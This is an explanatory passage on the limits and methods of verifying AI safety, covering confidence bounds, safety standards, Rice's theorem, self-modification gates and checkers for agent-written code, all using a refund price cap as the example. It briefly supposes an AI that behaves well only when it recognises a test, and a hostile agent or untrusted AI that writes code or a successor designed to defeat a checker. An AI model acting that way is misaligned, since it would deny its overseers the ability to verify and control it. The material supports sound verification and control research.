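A confidence bound instead puts an upper limit on the estimated rate at which a system fails. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing that test without a failure. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles, as with the shop's million past refunds.

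Both methods assume that future inputs resemble past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so earlier test results might no longer apply. An AI system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests.

A proof about every input doesn't need this assumption, but it requires a formula, and the shop may not have one for "the right refund for this damage". Statistical methods are a good choice there and for estimating how often a model misclassifies used items as unused. They can't establish a hard constraint, because even a correct 90% guarantee allows one failure in ten.

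### What safety standards ask for

Few safety standards deal with machine learning. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, name three that do: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. They report that these documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. IEC 61511, which covers safety systems in the process industry, doesn't consider neural networks, so it gives no guidance on what evidence would be enough to let a network trigger an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant.

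The newer standards recommend dividing the work among three kinds of specialist. A safety engineer analyses the risks and sets the general requirements. A control engineer turns them into concrete limits, such as a temperature that must never exceed 60°C. A formal-methods expert then expresses those limits as a formula for the verifier. The three may have to repeat the process several times, partly because they use different technical languages and often misunderstand one another. In Fink and colleagues' version of the process, a system that passes verification goes into use with monitoring.

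Other safety-critical industries require developers to state the assumptions behind their risk estimates, so that a regulator can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI. For the shop's network, those assumptions would cover the arithmetic on the deployed chips, the conversion of prices, the accuracy of the database and the reliability of the identity check.

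## What the undecidability theorems rule out

No tool can read any refund program and always report correctly whether it could ever break the online shop's price cap, however fast the computer. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem leaves open whether a particular program can be verified, so it does not support the claim, made in several recent papers, that nobody can verify advanced AI.

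### Rice's theorem and its proof

A question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program $M$ eventually stops on an input $w$. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always do this. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so either prediction would be wrong.

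Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs do. Let $\varphi_x$ be the function that program $x$ computes, which is undefined on inputs where $x$ runs forever. Let $P$ be a set that contains at least one such function but not all of them. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program $x$, whether $\varphi_x \in P$.

For the price cap, $P$ contains the functions that never return a refund above the price. Take any $M$ and $w$, and write this program:

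```
refund(request):
    run M on w
    return price_paid + 6
```

If $M$ runs forever on $w$, the program never pays and so never breaks the cap. If $M$ stops, the program overpays every customer by $6. A tool that could always determine whether such a program breaks the cap would therefore solve the halting problem. The proof for any other $P$ similarly compares the function that is undefined everywhere with another function, chosen so that exactly one of the two has $P$.

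The theorem rules out a tool that always finishes, is always right and works on every program. Dropping any one of these requirements makes a tool possible. A tool that may run forever can test the program on more and more requests, for longer and longer. It will eventually find any overpayment, but it can never confirm that a safe program is safe. A tool that only handles programs whose only output statement is `return min(amount, price_paid)` can approve them all immediately. The theorem covers only behaviour, so a tool can still check whether the code is under 100 lines long.

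### Finite systems and unlimited ones

The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed ReLU network over a bounded region. In that case, branch and bound can always determine eventually whether the network obeys the price cap, even though the problem is NP-complete.

A language model is also a finite function if its inputs and outputs have a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of inputs that are exactly 1,000 tokens long is

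$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}.$$

If the model samples its output at random, a verifier would have to check every output that has a nonzero probability. The question is decidable, but nobody will settle it by trying every input. A computer that had checked $10^{18}$ inputs a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$ inputs.

A large number of inputs doesn't necessarily make the task hopeless, though. The aircraft networks take real numbers as inputs, so in theory they accept even more, yet verifiers finish in seconds because they can rule out whole regions at once. Nobody has a comparable method for large language models, but Rice's theorem doesn't exclude one.

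A model run in a loop, with a memory that can grow without limit and a tool for running code, can carry out any program, so no algorithm can correctly decide for every such agent whether it respects the cap. A particular agent may still be easy to verify. If money can leave the shop only through a function that pays `min(requested, price_paid)`, a proof of the cap needs to cover only that function, whatever the agent reads or writes.

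For some other programs, a proof would be a major discovery. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026.

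Real computers have finite memory, so every such question about them is decidable in principle, but this is little help in building a general tool. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ possible states. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs of this size needs roughly $m$ bits of memory and, for some of those programs, must take on the order of $2^m$ steps.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

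*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from theorems by Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable behaviour. But people can prove things about particular programs that run on a laptop, even though the laptop can run any program that fits in its memory. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites undecidability and hardness results to argue that alignment is not solvable, but acknowledges that they are worst-case results.

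*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the broadest argument. It assumes that an AGI can run any program and rewrite itself, and concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of such systems infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. This conclusion follows from Rice's theorem when read as a claim about all such systems at once.

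The paper answers the objection that hardware is finite with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether a logical sentence is true in every finite structure. But a company needs a guarantee only for the hardware it has. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the question is decidable for any one finite structure, though possibly intractable. A data centre that rewrites its own software still has a maximum size, so it has only finitely many configurations.

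The paper's main new theorem is about self-modification. Let $\Phi$ be a rule that turns each program $x$ into its next version $\Phi(x)$. Then no algorithm can decide which programs belong to the set

$$\{x : \varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P\},$$

which contains the programs whose safety status survives the update. The theorem assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, and that $\Phi$ makes at least one safe program unsafe. It also assumes that a program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe after the update. That isn't true of the price cap, but a small change to the proof would cover it.

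The theorem Gumbau Mezquita relies on is about all programs, but a company has to verify only the versions its own system will go through. The theorem therefore doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose an agent rewrites a shop's refund policy every night, but the update rule always keeps `min(amount, price_paid)` as the only output line. The policy can keep changing forever, and the cap holds in every version. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting $\Phi$ can avoid the theorem, but says this sacrifices "some self-improvement capacity". In this example, the restriction only prevents the agent from refunding more than the customer paid.

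The paper also argues that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a finite part of a system's behaviour, so the system could misbehave just outside that part. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but a verifier can also read the code, and a proof about the line with `min` covers infinitely many requests.

A supervisor can be far simpler than the agent it supervises. For example, a gate that only compares a refund with a price enforces the refund cap. The claim that only another AGI could adequately supervise an AGI, and that this supervisor would need its own, and so on, is therefore mistaken in a similar way.

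In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study automatic gates that decide whether to accept an AI system's updates to itself. They prove that no gate that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject every other update. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Useful gates are still possible, such as one that accepts only updates with a machine-checked proof of improvement. This gate never accepts a bad update, but it fails to accept infinitely many good ones.

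A time limit on each evaluation makes an exact gate possible, but it also changes what the gate measures. In one construction, a system can solve ten tasks but scores 0 because it solves them all too slowly for the gate's time limit. Each update makes the system fast enough at one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen to 5, but the system can solve only five tasks.

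### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) presents five mathematical arguments that highly capable AI can't be made safe. The verification argument concerns computational difficulty rather than undecidability. Yao considers systems that can compute any yes/no function of an $m$-bit input, and the problem is to decide whether a given system is unsafe on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its inputs. Yao proves that this problem is coNP-complete when $\varepsilon < 2^{-m}$, which allows no unsafe inputs at all. Checking a single input is quick, but nobody knows a fast general method for confirming that no input is unsafe.

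The proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. Checking that the system is safe on every input therefore means deciding whether the formula is always true, which is a standard hard problem. A single unsafe input makes up a share of $2^{-m}$, so the condition on $\varepsilon$ requires the system to be safe on every input.

Yao then applies this result to a tolerance of one failure in a billion. But the proof covers that tolerance only if $10^{-9}$ is below $2^{-m}$, which means $m$ is at most 29. A system with 29-bit inputs has about 540 million possible inputs, and a computer can test them all. For longer inputs, about three billion random tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on such inputs is below one in a billion.

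The hardness result does apply to hard constraints, because they allow no failures. But it concerns the hardest systems to verify, and a designer may have an easier one. Yao replies that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a capable system will seek out the rare inputs that cause harm. However, a proof covers every input, including those. Verification is hard when a system's structure is difficult to analyse, and a capable AI doesn't make the structure harder to analyse by finding a harmful input. An untrusted AI could deliberately design a successor that no verifier can check, but the operator could then refuse to run it.

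Another of the five arguments is that safe settings of a ReLU network's parameters have *measure zero*, meaning that a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe. The proof is wrong. It treats the network's safety margin as a continuous function of the parameters, so if one setting exceeds the required margin, all sufficiently close settings do too, and these fill a region of positive volume.

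The price cap gives a counterexample. If a network with one parameter $w$ refunds $w$ times the price, every $w$ from 0 to 1 respects the cap. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies had a hazard probability below 1%, so low-risk systems can also be found by chance, though rarely.

### Checking programs written by an agent

Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which of them may run. Every approval or rejection needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows whether such evidence can exist for every program that breaks or follows a rule:

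| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed number of steps and for a fixed set of inputs | Yes | Yes |

Monitors face similar limits on a single trace, but these results cover all of a program's runs.

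For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that the checker can't approve. The program searches for the checker's evidence that the program itself is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so a sound checker can't approve it. As a result, the search never succeeds and the program never performs the forbidden action. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. For four simple checkers, the extra code was under 950 characters.

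A time limit makes the first rule decidable, but no checker can be both fast and right every time. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives well before the time limit is wrong about that program. In tests of eight checkers, each on a program written to defeat it, only the checker that ran the program for the full time was right.

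Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions and excluded those the methods couldn't classify as safe or unsafe. About 1.6% of the rest were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed every one. But a hostile agent doesn't write random programs, so this result offers little reassurance to an organization facing one.

The paper's conclusion follows from its theorems, mainly because it is modest. Pérez-Acle states that the results are worst-case and don't show that deployed agents fail. The results apply if an agent submits code in a general-purpose language with no time limit, the rule concerns the code's behaviour, and every verdict needs checkable evidence. A refund agent that only fills in the amount and payment method of a tool call doesn't meet these conditions.

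### Building systems that are easy to prove safe

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts Rice's theorem and concludes that designers should stop trying to verify arbitrary AI systems. It proposes starting with a finite set of components proved to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This produces an infinite collection of systems that all provably have the property.

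For example, if two refund rules both respect the price cap, so does a rule that uses one for members and the other for everyone else. A rule that adds the two refunds might exceed the cap, as in the earlier case of the $66 refund for a $60 kettle. The designer must either leave out addition or apply the cap again to the total.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) expands the argument. If a model always finishes and a program can judge its output, the system can replace any output the judge rejects with one it approves. This is the same idea as the run-time check on refunds, and it works without any analysis of the model. But an agent that calls a model in a loop may never finish, so the paper adds a step counter that forces it to stop.

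Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable. This is true if its inputs have a maximum size, as in their example of a neural network, but a counterexample from Pérez-Acle shows that it isn't true in general. Adapted to the shop, the program takes a request number $n$ and a price $p$ and returns

$$f(n, p) = \begin{cases} p + 6 & \text{if } M \text{ stops on } w \text{ within } n \text{ steps,} \\ p & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

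This program answers every request, and it breaks the cap for some $n$ if and only if $M$ halts on $w$. Deciding whether such a program respects the cap is therefore as hard as the halting problem.

Even with bounded inputs, deciding a property may take far too long. A machine with one megabit of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states. Melo and colleagues suggest a much lower limit of something like $2^{80}$ steps, which would take two weeks at $10^{18}$ steps a second. They point out that a guarantee of stopping doesn't make a system aligned, and that there are many other systems that nobody can prove either aligned or misaligned. A company that runs only systems it can prove aligned will therefore reject some safe ones.

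### What an incomplete checker costs

Pérez-Acle describes the gatekeeper's task in terms of three sets. Let $P$ be all the safe programs, $O$ the ones the gatekeeper is obliged to allow, and $A$ the ones it approves. It needs only

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

The second inclusion is soundness. Completeness would require $A = P$, but a shop doesn't need to run every safe program. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of the Linux operating system, admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

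Rejecting safe programs can do very little harm, because a programmer can often rewrite a rejected program so that it passes. Suppose a refund program uses a complicated formula that never exceeds the price, but the checker can't prove this. Adding `min(amount, price_paid)` at the end leaves every refund unchanged and makes the proof easy. The same change works for any program that respects the cap, so a checker that requires this line rejects many safe programs but still allows every safe refund policy.

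Rewriting a rejected program so that the checker approves it doesn't work for every rule. Suppose a sound checker approves only programs that answer every request with a number. Someone could list the approved programs and define a new function whose answer to request $n$ is one more than the $n$th program's answer. The new function also answers every request, but it differs from the $n$th approved program on request $n$, so the checker rejects every program that computes it, however the program is written. A shop would lose little from this, because it could stop any program after a minute and pass the request to a person.

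### Three grades of difficulty

The same price cap can lead to an impossible task or a trivial one, depending on what the shop tries to check:

| Grade | Example | Why | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable | Decide, for every possible program with unlimited memory, whether it ever overpays | The answers would solve the halting problem | Run only programs that come with a proof |
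| Decidable but intractable | Decide whether a particular large language model ever proposes an overpayment, for inputs of 1,000 tokens | There are $10^{5{,}000}$ inputs, and nobody knows a good enough shortcut | Estimate the failure rate, and check the output |
| Cheap to check | Decide whether one proposed refund exceeds the price | It takes one comparison | Check every refund before paying it |

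Better methods can make an intractable question manageable, as they did for the aircraft networks, but they cannot make the halting problem decidable. The shop never has to solve the halting problem, because it can choose which programs to run.
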